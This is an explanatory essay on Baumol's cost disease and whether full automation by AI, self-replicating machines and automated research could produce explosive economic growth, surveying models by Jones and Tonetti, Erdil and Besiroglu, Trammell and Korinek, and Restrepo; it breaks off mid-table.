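# Can full automation and new goods remove the Baumol limit on AI-driven growth?

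## Why slow sectors can hold back growth

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of labour-intensive services, such as teaching and live music, to become more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. The American economist William Baumol developed the theory in the 1960s while studying the finances of theatres, orchestras and city governments. Economists have since used it to explain rising college fees and the long shift of workers from factories to services. It is also the main economic reason for doubting that artificial intelligence will make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now.

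The disputed forecast is of explosive growth, which Davidson (2021) defined in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's summary of that work, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Explosive growth would be ten times faster and would double the world economy every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

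### Two sectors and one wage

Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides economic activities into two groups. In "progressive" activities, inventions, machinery and large-scale production keep raising output per hour of work. In "nonprogressive" ones, output per hour rises only occasionally. Baumol attributed the difference to the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. In a lesson or a concert, the work is close to being the product. People judge a school partly by its class sizes, and a half-hour horn quintet still takes two and a half hours of musicians' time. Baumol called the distinction a matter of degree, and noted that recordings and broadcasts had already given audiences close substitutes for live performance.

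In the model, the slow sector produces Y₁ = aL₁ and the fast sector produces Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ, where L₁ and L₂ are the labour each employs and a and b are constants. Output per worker therefore stays constant in the slow sector and grows at the rate r in the fast one. Labour is the only cost. Workers can move between the sectors, so both must pay the same wage, which rises at the rate r, in step with productivity in the fast sector. In that sector, higher output per worker offsets the higher wage, so the cost of a unit stays constant. The slow sector pays the same rising wage for the same output per worker, so its unit cost rises without limit. If factory productivity grows 2% a year and an orchestra's does not grow, a concert costs 2% more every year and twice as much after 35 years.

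The effect on the economy depends on how buyers divide their spending. Baumol first assumed that they spend a constant share on each sector. They then buy less and less of the slow sector's output relative to the fast sector's, as happened with handmade pottery and with great houses that needed a large staff, and growth does not slow. If buyers, or a government paying subsidies, instead keep the two outputs in a fixed ratio, the fast sector needs fewer workers each year and the slow sector needs more, so workers move from the fast sector to the slow one. The growth rate of the economy is then r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), where r is the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector and K is the number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker at the start. With r at 2% and the workforce split evenly, growth begins at 1% a year and falls to about 0.66% after 35 years and to less than 0.25% after a century.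 Baumol thought retailing and higher education fit this second case, because people keep buying both as the cost rises.

### How a slow sector weighs on the total

Few buyers insist on exact proportions, so the general case needs a way to average fast and slow sectors. Real GDP growth does this by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by its current spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumer goods as g = Σ sᵢgᵢ, where sᵢ is good i's spending share and gᵢ is the growth of its quantity. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total.

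Suppose AI makes one sector grow 50% a year while everything else grows 1%. If the fast sector takes 20% of spending, total growth is 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1%, or 10.8%. Some years later, its products have become so cheap that they take only 5% of spending. The sector still grows 50% a year, but total growth is now 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1%, or 3.45%. As the sector's share approaches zero, total growth falls toward 1%. The Baumol constraint is this limiting effect of slow-improving sectors on total growth, and it strengthens as their share of spending rises.

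The word "current" in the definition matters a good deal because measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, valued every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. Since then it has used chain-weighting, which measures each year's growth with prices from that year and the year before, then multiplies the yearly changes together. BEA's handbook chapter *Estimating Methods* illustrates the difference with a basket of fruit. Apple sales double from 10 to 20 while orange sales fall from 30 to 20, and the price of oranges doubles. The quantity of fruit grows 20% at first-year prices but only 6% at second-year prices, which give more weight to the drop in oranges. The official method takes the geometric mean, 12.7%. Under fixed prices, a product whose quantity grew enormously would still be valued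 at its old, high price, so total growth could stay fast indefinitely. Under chain-weighting, the product's influence on total growth falls along with its share of spending.

Whether the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities they buy for each 1% change in the ratio of the prices. When σ is above 1, the goods are substitutes, and a good that becomes cheaper attracts a larger share of spending. When σ is below 1, the goods are complements, and buyers take more of the cheaper good but not enough to make up for its lower price, so the slow sector's share of spending rises. At a σ of 0.5, for example, halving the relative price raises relative purchases by only about 41%. Baumol's two cases are a σ of 1, where spending shares stay constant, and a σ of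 zero, where buyers never change the proportions in which they buy the goods.

*Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025), an essay on AI and growth, works through the case where σ is zero, using an economy that makes only houses and computer code. People want the two in equal amounts. At the start, half the workers build houses and half write code. Coding productivity then grows without limit while building productivity stays constant. Workers move into building until nearly everyone is a builder, and output of both goods approaches a limit of twice its starting level. Tastes need not be this rigid for growth to stop. As the economists Ngai and Pissarides showed in 2007, spending and labour converge on the slow good whenever σ is below 1, and if that good does not improve at all, total growth goes to zero.

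The same essay warns against reading too much into that zero. An economy with almost free code differs greatly from one on the edge of recession, even if measured growth is zero in both. Measured growth tracks living standards over the long run only if people have identical and homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor divide their budgets in the same proportions. Trammell points out that they do not, since a billionaire spends a far smaller share on basic food than a starving person does. The Baumol constraint therefore applies to GDP growth, and AI could still improve life a great deal while measured GDP barely grows.

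### Slow goods and slow tasks

So far, the slow part of the economy has been a good that consumers buy, but it can also be a task, which is one step in producing a good. Aghion, Jones and Jones switch between these two interpretations in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* because the same equations describe both. Farming, for example, requires tilling, planting and harvesting, so even a perfect harvester is of little use if the field hasn't been planted.

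*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the task version. It combines the quantities Yᵢ of all the tasks into total output, Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)). When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task performed in infinite quantity contributes zero to the sum. If every task but one is infinite, total output therefore equals the output of the remaining task. If the others are very large but finite, total output is lower than that. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. They are also called bottleneck tasks, because output cannot keep growing unless they expand.

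Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. Nobody has measured it directly across all tasks, so they rely on studies of how easily firms substitute machinery for labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because firms can also respond by automating more tasks, which makes machinery and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They also point to computers. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. A falling share is what we would expect when something becomes abundant and its complements do not. This is weaker evidence about AI, because the share also depends on how many tasks computers can do, and earlier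 computers could do far fewer.

The same paper estimates that about 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines for tasks already automated. On this account, the weak links fairly soon limit the gains from better machines, and most growth has come from automating more tasks. The estimate rests on the assumed σ and on a list of automated tasks that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT, so the exact figure deserves little trust, though the direction of the effect is more believable.

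Slow goods and slow tasks call for different remedies. Consumers can replace a slow good by buying something else, and the result depends on their tastes. Switching purchases does not help with a slow task that nearly every product requires, such as transport or safety checks. Someone has to build a machine that does the task, and buyers of the finished product may never notice. The two cases overlap when people are paying for the human effort itself. For example, a robot might play every note of the horn quintet, but part of the audience would still want to watch five people play it.

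### The objection applied to AI

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and ask what happens as machines perform more and more of the tasks in an economy where σ is below 1. Each newly automated task raises the automated share of the economy, but machines also keep accumulating, which makes their output cheaper and lowers that share. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the fraction of tasks automated approaches 100%. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and the owners of machines receive only about a third of income. Workers earn about two thirds, even though they do a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

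That simulation leaves out improvements in the machines themselves. When Aghion and colleagues add these and time automation to keep income shares constant, growth speeds up. They also show that growth can explode once machines do every task. Their objection therefore applies only while something essential hardly improves. Growth then depends less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

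Tasks that don't depend on human work can also hold back growth. If a superintelligent AI raised productivity without limit in some tasks but couldn't improve the rest, output would depend on the rest. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with electricity generation. The fastest computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much work they can get out of heat. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period, which Aghion and colleagues take as a possible warning about AI.

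Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, had already argued that a singularity depends on how far information can substitute for conventional inputs. He tested this on the data of the time and judged that a singularity was not near, but his tests predate every AI system now in wide use. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes the possibility of faster growth seriously but argues that the large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

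Slow sectors might stop holding back growth for several reasons. AI and robots could take over the slow tasks, perhaps all of them, and growth might not depend on whatever work remained for people. Consumers could accept machines in place of human service, or spend more on the things that become cheap. New goods could replace those the slow sectors produce. Wages might also fall, which would remove the first step in Baumol's argument, that slow sectors have to match the rising pay in fast ones.

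## What changes when the last essential task is automated

AI and robots could remove the Baumol constraint by taking over the tasks where productivity grows slowly, but when tasks are complements, they have to take over every essential one. If machines do 99% of the essential tasks and people do the rest forever, the economy may become many times richer than today's, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 1%. If machines do all the essential tasks, including making more machines, human work no longer limits growth, and growth can keep accelerating.

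### What almost full automation adds

Jones and Tonetti work out the limit from a deliberately extreme assumption. A group of tasks that now accounts for a share s of all costs becomes infinitely productive, and everything else stays as it was. Call the output of that group F and the output of the remaining tasks R. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^ρ = aF^ρ + bR^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a and b are constants that reflect how much each group matters. In competitive markets, each group's share of costs equals its share of the right-hand side, so bR^ρ equals (1 − s)Y^ρ. Now let F grow without limit. With σ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, and the new level of output, Y′, satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ. Dividing by Y^ρ and taking the root gives the gain:

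Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, unlimited software of any quality would raise GDP by only 0.9%. With σ at 0.5, the gain would be 2%, which is the figure Jones gave at a Stanford reunion in May 2026. With σ at 0.75, it would be 6%.

Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, makes up a much larger share of the economy. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. Infinite productivity in that third of the economy would raise output by 19% at a σ of 0.3 (their paper prints 18%), by 50% at 0.5, and by nearly 240% at 0.75. A σ of 0.3 is on the pessimistic side of the usual estimates.

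These figures also leave the displaced workers idle. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar calculation but let the freed workers and equipment move to the tasks that remain. If a tenth of tasks remain, each one receives ten times as much input as before, and output is ten times higher than the first formula implies. At a σ of 0.5, the gain is 100-fold instead of 10-fold. In general the exponent rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), provided all tasks start out costing the same. The larger exponent also appears elsewhere in Jones and Tonetti's model, where machines take over tasks and a fixed workforce crowds into the others. At a σ of 0.3, the two versions compare as follows:

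| Share of costs that becomes infinitely productive | Output multiplies by (other inputs stay put) | Output multiplies by (freed inputs move) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.03 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |
| 99.9% | 19 | 19,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The middle column applies if a displaced accountant can do no other useful work. The right-hand column applies if the accountant immediately becomes as good an electrician as existing electricians. Reality would presumably fall in between, which leaves a very wide range. Both columns also assume infinite productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI supplied only nine times the human input on each task, output could rise no more than tenfold even under full automation.

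The middle column rises by about 35% each time the share left for people halves. Moving from 98% to 99% automation therefore raises it by the same proportion as automating the first half of the economy. In Jones's related example of a chain with 20 links, making 17 of them infinitely strong may have only modest effects. If the links cost the same, the formula gives a gain of about 2.3 times.

Every row except the last describes a one-off rise in the level of output. Growth can still be explosive during that rise. A 100-fold increase would average more than 30% a year if it took 17 years or less, and a 3.6-fold increase would do so over four years. Afterwards, growth depends again on the work people still do. At 100% automation, no such work is left, so R drops out of the equation and the limit disappears. Output then depends on how many machines there are and how well they work.

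### Three long-run outcomes

A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. That depends on how good machines are at the task relative to people, and on how expensive workers are relative to machines. Jones and Tonetti rank all tasks from easiest to hardest for machines. In their model, the long-run outcome depends on the hardest tasks.

Suppose first that machines can do nothing useful in the hardest 5% of tasks, however high wages rise. These tasks might include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Once machines make everything else abundant, output per person grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year. They note that a graduate today, working without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than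 a graduate was in 1950.

If machines can instead do the hardest task, but badly, full automation arrives at a definite date, because rising wages eventually make even a bad machine cheaper than a worker. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows how this can happen without any improvement in robots. In its model, an economy can build ordinary equipment, which helps workers, or robots, which replace them. As equipment accumulates, wages rise while the cost of a robot stays the same. Robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds the cost of a robot multiplied by α/(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to equipment. If α is one third, the threshold is half the cost of a robot.

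Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. On those figures, a robot that could do everything a worker does would already pay for itself at a price of about $850,000. No such robot is for sale, so the obstacle today is capability more than cost. But under the model, if wages kept rising, machines able to do all work would eventually be worth building, however high their price.

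In an intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it. In Jones and Tonetti's version, machines are useless only at the last task on the line. They constructed some examples in which growth explodes and others in which it stays finite. Growth also stays finite in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, settling at a steady rate while workers keep two thirds of income. They add that if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital ends up with all the income and the economy behaves as though automation were complete.

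According to Trammell and Korinek, who draw on work by Korinek and Suh, human tasks hold back output only while people are scarcer in them than machines are in other tasks. If human tasks disappear faster than machines accumulate, workers crowd into the few that remain, and some go back to tasks that machines can also do. An extra machine can then do the same work as an extra worker, so adding machines is enough to keep output growing.

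For their own model, Jones and Tonetti summarise the race in a single number, Φ. It measures a loop in which higher output pays for more research, research improves the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. Using current data, Φ is roughly

(h + x/(1 − σ))/g

where h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth rate of the economy. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes even though people always keep some tasks. At the average pace of automation across American business, about 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, Φ comes out at 0.95. At the computer industry's pace, about 4%, it is 2.06. A lower σ reduces Φ, which is how weak links slow the loop down.

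A Φ of 0.95 is so close to the boundary that a small change in it would greatly change the forecast. With the population growing 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth would very slowly approach 19% a year, while a Φ of 0.90 implies 9%.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a more favourable result with a model in which machines improve as data accumulate, and data for every task grow without limit. Automation approaches 100% only in the infinite future, yet production comes to depend entirely on capital, because machines take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. This holds when tasks are complements or weak substitutes. The outcome therefore depends not only on the human share of tasks shrinking towards zero, but also on whether machines keep improving at both the hardest tasks and the ones they already do.

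### When machines make more machines

In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because people have to run them. A workshop with ten carpenters gains little from a thirtieth lathe. If machines can do the carpenters' work too, each new lathe can come with its own operator, and doubling the machines doubles the output. Economists call this the AK model, after its equation

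Y = AK

where K is the number of machines and A is what each produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year.

Let v be the fraction of output invested in new machines, and let d be the fraction of machines that wear out each year. The economy adds vAK machines a year and loses dK, so the stock of machines and output both grow at the rate vA − d. Growth continues even if nobody invents anything, because a shortage of workers never limits what the machines can produce.

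Full automation removes the human limit on growth, but explosive growth also requires that machines can quickly produce their own value. Jones and Tonetti assume that the present economy has capital worth about 2.5 years of output, invests 20% of its output, and loses 5% of its capital each year. If a fully automated economy needed just as much capital for each unit of output, A (output per unit of capital) would be 0.4 and growth would be 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, much as it is now. To grow 30% a year with the same investment and depreciation rates, it would need an A of 1.75, so the average machine would have to produce its own value in about seven months.

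Erdil and Besiroglu estimated whether AI workers could meet that requirement. In their model, technology stays constant and investment builds both AI workers and ordinary capital. The cost of an AI worker depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and the chip prices of the time, the hardware and electricity for each AI worker cost about $15,000, and the economy would grow 30% a year if it saved at least 20% of its output. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, explosive growth looked unlikely at those prices.

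Their figure also leaves out robot bodies. If each AI worker needed another $100,000 of equipment, roughly the price they give for an industrial welding robot, the economy would have to save about 83% of its output under the same formula. These numbers will change, since chips were halving in price about every two and a half years and robots could become cheaper too, but they suggest that the price of physical equipment could matter more than the price of computing.

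Trammell illustrates the argument with robots that can make everything, including more robots. As technology improves, A and the growth rate rise until robots reproduce as fast as is physically possible. To show how high that limit may be, Trammell cites octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. An economy that saved a fifth of its output and reproduced at that rate would grow 50,000-fold a year. Trammell considers the octopus rate a loose lower bound on what is possible, because there is no particular reason evolution would have found the fastest method, and because a robot economy could divide the work along a specialised supply chain, while each octopus egg has to develop into a whole octopus by itself.

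The octopus is less convincing as an estimate of economic growth, because eggs are far from being adult animals, most hatchlings die, and the rate holds only where food is plentiful. Trammell partly concedes this last point in noting that octopuses need enough natural resources. The comparison shows that small, self-copying systems can multiply far faster than anything in economic history, but it is little guide to how quickly a factory, a mine and a power grid could copy themselves together. Trammell's argument also depends on homothetic preferences, because otherwise spending could shift toward goods made by slower machines and pull measured growth down.

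Growth in living standards also depends on which goods can be made without human labour. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots can build more robots on their own, but consumer goods still require human labour. The stock of robots then grows very quickly, but as long as machines and labour are complements in making consumer goods, consumption growth is limited by how fast workers become more productive. For example, a fully automated chip factory would not bring rapid growth in living standards if everything households bought still required an hour of human work.

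### Automating research as well

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, machines do every task in making goods, technology (A) improves at a steady rate g, and output grows at the rate g + vA − d. The growth rate keeps rising with A but remains finite on any given date. If A starts at 1.75 in the economy above and rises 5% a year, growth starts at 35% and reaches 70% when A has doubled, about 14 years later.

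If machines also do every task in research, output can mathematically become infinite within a finite time. Better ideas raise output, higher output allows more machines to be built, and more machines find ideas faster. In a simplified case, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. No physical economy could do this, but nothing in the equations slows growth, so the limit would have to come from something they leave out.

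The result also assumes that existing ideas make new ones easier to find, but research on American productivity suggests they have become harder to find. Using those estimates, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would not produce an explosion. With the population growing 1% a year, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

The case for explosive growth is much stronger when machines take over goods production as well as research. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth then accelerates if doubling the machines and other inputs that investment can expand raises output by at least about 60%, even as ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, doubling those inputs should nearly double output unless land or another fixed input limits production.

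These results require complete automation only because tasks are complements. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is 1, growth can explode with only half the tasks in production and research automated.

### The dispute over the last few per cent

Supporters of the explosive forecast complain that their critics rarely say how tight the supposed limits are. Erdil and Besiroglu write that many objections "lack quantitative specificity". A bottleneck of unspecified strength could hold growth to 3% a year or stop it only after output had risen a thousandfold. Trammell similarly complains that economists often answer the argument about self-reproducing robots with a vague reference to bottlenecks, even when the robots in the scenario can do everything people do.

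Erdil and Besiroglu therefore try to measure the bottlenecks. For the tasks that people might keep, they consider a σ of 0.45 to 0.87 plausible. With 10% of tasks left to people, their example of a large remainder, this range gives gains too big to dismiss. A σ below about a third could prevent such gains. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is just below that threshold, and they regard estimates like these as upper limits on how easily tasks replace one another. The two papers therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about the value of σ. Even at 0.3, the version with moving inputs gives a 27-fold gain when a tenth of tasks remain. With a quarter of tasks remaining and a σ of one third, the gain falls to eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this combination could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

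They then consider inputs other than labour, and conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold before energy or land became a firm limit, even without any gain in efficiency. The sunlight reaching the Earth is about a thousand times human energy use, and built-up land covers only about 1.5% of habitable land. The capital stock would have to grow about 30% a year, whereas China's economy grew about 10% a year during its long boom and about 15% in its fastest years.

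Erdil and Besiroglu start from a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth has accelerated tenfold, based on how often that has happened in the past. They then lower that estimate and judge such a bottleneck unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their figures for sunlight and land are reassuring about how far output could eventually rise, but less so about how fast, because doubling China's best rate across the whole world is a large extrapolation. Whether some goods stay scarce after machines can do all the work is a separate question.

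Economists who doubt the forecast can reply that it depends entirely on automation reaching 100%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, accepts that gains could be very large if machines made everything at almost no cost. It calls that outcome "hard to imagine" because AI cannot create land or natural resources, and organisations and politics change slowly. This is a fair challenge to the premise, but it is no more precise than the objections Erdil and Besiroglu criticise.

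Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US data from 1950 to 2023, when the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to about four fifths. In the model, these data are consistent with people always doing 3% of tasks, with their share shrinking toward zero, and with full automation, so Jones and Tonetti had to assume what happens to the hardest tasks to automate. They find that growth eventually accelerates a great deal unless some essential tasks always require people.

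Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) therefore accepts their model but rejects their assumptions about robots. The post argues that once human labour is no longer a weak link, the value of σ stops mattering, and the remaining dispute is about when general-purpose robots can match an ordinary worker. This is right about σ between human and automated tasks, but energy or materials could still become weak links, as the post acknowledges.

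*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies another assumption that may make the last tasks look harder to automate than they are. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea adds to a single stock and improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Real companies can choose which tasks to work on. If one task limits an entire industry's output, a machine that does it is very valuable, so research money should flow toward that task. How much this helps depends on whether such tasks haven't been automated because few people have tried or because they are difficult. Decades of well-funded work on self-driving cars suggest that some are difficult.

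In all these results, 100% automation means automating every task that production cannot do without. Bayesian Investor accepts that dementia care and professional sport may still be done by humans, but argues that an expanding industrial economy would not need them. If so, every task that growth depends on could be automated while many people still had jobs.

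## Human work that growth does not depend on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo presents a formal model that divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. He argues that long-run growth requires machines to do only the bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed forever while the rest of the economy grows, and its price never passes some ceiling. If enough work is supplementary, many people could keep jobs in which productivity never improves, and growth would not suffer.

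This is compatible with Baumol's theory. If the quantity and price of some work are both capped, total spending on it is capped too, so its share of a growing economy falls toward zero.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work are feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions, moving goods, and keeping countries safe and orderly. Examples of supplementary work are arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work, and perhaps academic economics. Restrepo's July 2025 draft called this work "accessory" and also listed religious and civic organisations and nature preservation. People may value all of this supplementary work, but Restrepo doubts that they would treat a smaller supply of it as a crisis.

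In the formal definitions, X(ω) is the amount of work of type ω, F is the economy's output from all types of work together, and F_ω is the extra output from one more unit of type ω.

- Work is a bottleneck if, on every path along which F grows without bound, either X(ω) or F_ω also grows without bound.
- Work is supplementary if F can grow without bound on at least one path while X(ω) and F_ω both stay bounded.

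Suppose an economy produces essentials, G, and handmade crafts, H, and its output is Y = G + GH/(G + H). If G stays fixed, output can never exceed 2G, however many crafts people make, so essentials are a bottleneck. If H stays at 1 while G rises from 1 to 99, output rises from 1.5 to 99.99. An extra unit of crafts never adds more than one unit of output, so crafts are supplementary.

The formula that Jones and Tonetti use does not allow for supplementary work. The value of one more unit of a task is proportional to (Y/X)^(1/σ), where X is the quantity of the task. If X stays fixed, that value grows without limit as Y does, even when σ is above 1 and the economy could grow without more of the task. Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is therefore broader than the usual one. The model also cannot establish that supplementary work exists, because that is an assumption about production and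 tastes.

### From two premises to a growth rate

Restrepo's first premise is that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. The compute needed to replace one unit of human work of type ω, written α(ω), may be enormous, but it eventually settles at a finite value. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work requires. For work that seems to need a human touch, Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for its absence.

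The second premise is that total compute, Q, grows without bound. Restrepo notes that the world's computing capacity rose from about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ today. He cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

People and machines can both supply each type of work, so X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω), where L(ω) is the human labour and Q(ω) the compute assigned to it. The proof then has two steps:

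1. Output must grow without bound. The economy could always divide its compute equally among all types of work. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every type of work doubles output. Output would therefore grow at least in proportion to compute.
2. People cannot remain the only ones doing a bottleneck task. A fixed number of people can do only a fixed amount of it, so by definition the value of one more unit must rise without limit. The value of extra compute elsewhere does not rise, because compute is becoming more plentiful. At some point, moving compute to the bottleneck task adds more output than it costs.

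Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines would each specialise in what they do relatively best, because specialisation need not be complete on both sides. Machines are like a very large country that trades with a small one and may still produce both goods itself.

A small example shows how automation changes the growth of output. Suppose output is Y = √(X₁X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done on two tasks. Machines do the first task, which uses one unit of compute per unit of work. They could do the second using 100 units of compute per unit of work, but for now 100 people with no other skill do it, each supplying one unit of work. With Q units of compute, output is then 10√Q, so compute has to quadruple for output to double.

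Once compute reaches 10,000 units, it is worth using some of it on the second task. Each person now contributes as much as 100 units of compute, so an economy with Q units of compute has the equivalent of Q + 10,000. Half goes to each task, and output becomes (Q + 10,000)/20, which depends on the sum of compute and labour rather than their product. With a million units of compute, output is 50,500, compared with 10,000 if only people did the second task.

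Restrepo proves that the same change happens for any production function that meets the model's conditions. In the long run,

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s)) + N

Here A is the output from one unit of compute and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s) is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where replacement takes the most compute. The sum covers people who compete with machines at that task. N is the contribution of everyone else, including those who do supplementary work that is not worth automating. Everything except AQ is constant, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Wages also have an upper limit in this formula, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

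Growth could be very fast. A thousandfold increase between 1980 and 2007 is about 29% a year, which would put GDP growth close to the explosive threshold. That comparison is generous, however, because physical work also requires energy and robots, so power plants and robots would have to multiply about as fast as chips have.

### Why automated science does not explode in this model

Restrepo also lets machines do research. Technology, Z, multiplies all output, and its growth rate is Z^(−β) times the amount of research. The positive number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Once machines do all the research, the amount of research grows at the same rate as compute, g. Technology can then grow steadily only if Z^β also grows at g, so technology grows at g/β and output at g(1 + 1/β). With β at 3, 20% annual growth in compute would produce output growth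 of about 27%, compared with 20% without automated research. This higher growth rate stays constant, so output never becomes infinite.

Growth explodes in the models of Aghion and colleagues and of Trammell and Korinek because people invest part of output in more machines. Restrepo, by contrast, fixes the growth of compute from outside the model, so a richer economy cannot buy computers any faster.

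Changing that one assumption is enough to make growth in Restrepo's model explosive. If a constant share of output goes to new compute and compute does not wear out, the growth rate of compute is proportional to Z. The two growth equations together then imply that, in the long run, Q is proportional to Z^(β+1). The growth rate of technology is proportional to Z^(−β)Q, and therefore to Z itself, so output becomes infinite in finite time however large β is. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion for an economy that automates both production and research.

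Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion "requires an exploding amount of compute". The lack of an explosion in the model therefore follows from its assumption about compute and is not much evidence about what would happen. Companies pay for data centres out of revenue and borrowing, so it seems more realistic to assume that investment rises with output, although construction times and materials could limit how quickly it rises.

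Better software could have a similar effect even with a fixed stock of chips. Restrepo rules this out in the long run because the compute needed for each task settles at a constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead treats the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency. More efficient software lets the same compute run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. With compute constant, progress explodes if the returns to adding researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The paper calls this an explosion of efficiency or labour, because the AI needs less compute to run but does not necessarily become more intelligent.

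*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds research tasks that only people can do. In its model, research capacity depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the shrinking of the human-only share of tasks. The Baumol constraint can therefore weaken the software loop too.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loop through technology with the loop through investment. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This estimate depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

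### Which work would really be supplementary

Restrepo accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on future tastes, technology and problems. In their *Discussion* of the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of professional athletes. Spectators value human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say what an AI equivalent of the athlete's work would be. If this is right, the first premise is false for sport.

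Thompson and colleagues then show that growth may not need such a strong premise, because machines only have to be able to do some set of tasks that can sustain growth by themselves. In one economy they describe, even the first unit of any task has a limited value, so every task is supplementary and expanding any one of them is enough for growth. Athletes could then remain human without slowing growth.

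Whether a real human service behaves this way depends on how its price responds as people become richer. Suppose machines cannot supply the service at all, and a fixed number of people provide a fixed amount of it while compute keeps growing:

| Price of the service as output grows | Its share of spending | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
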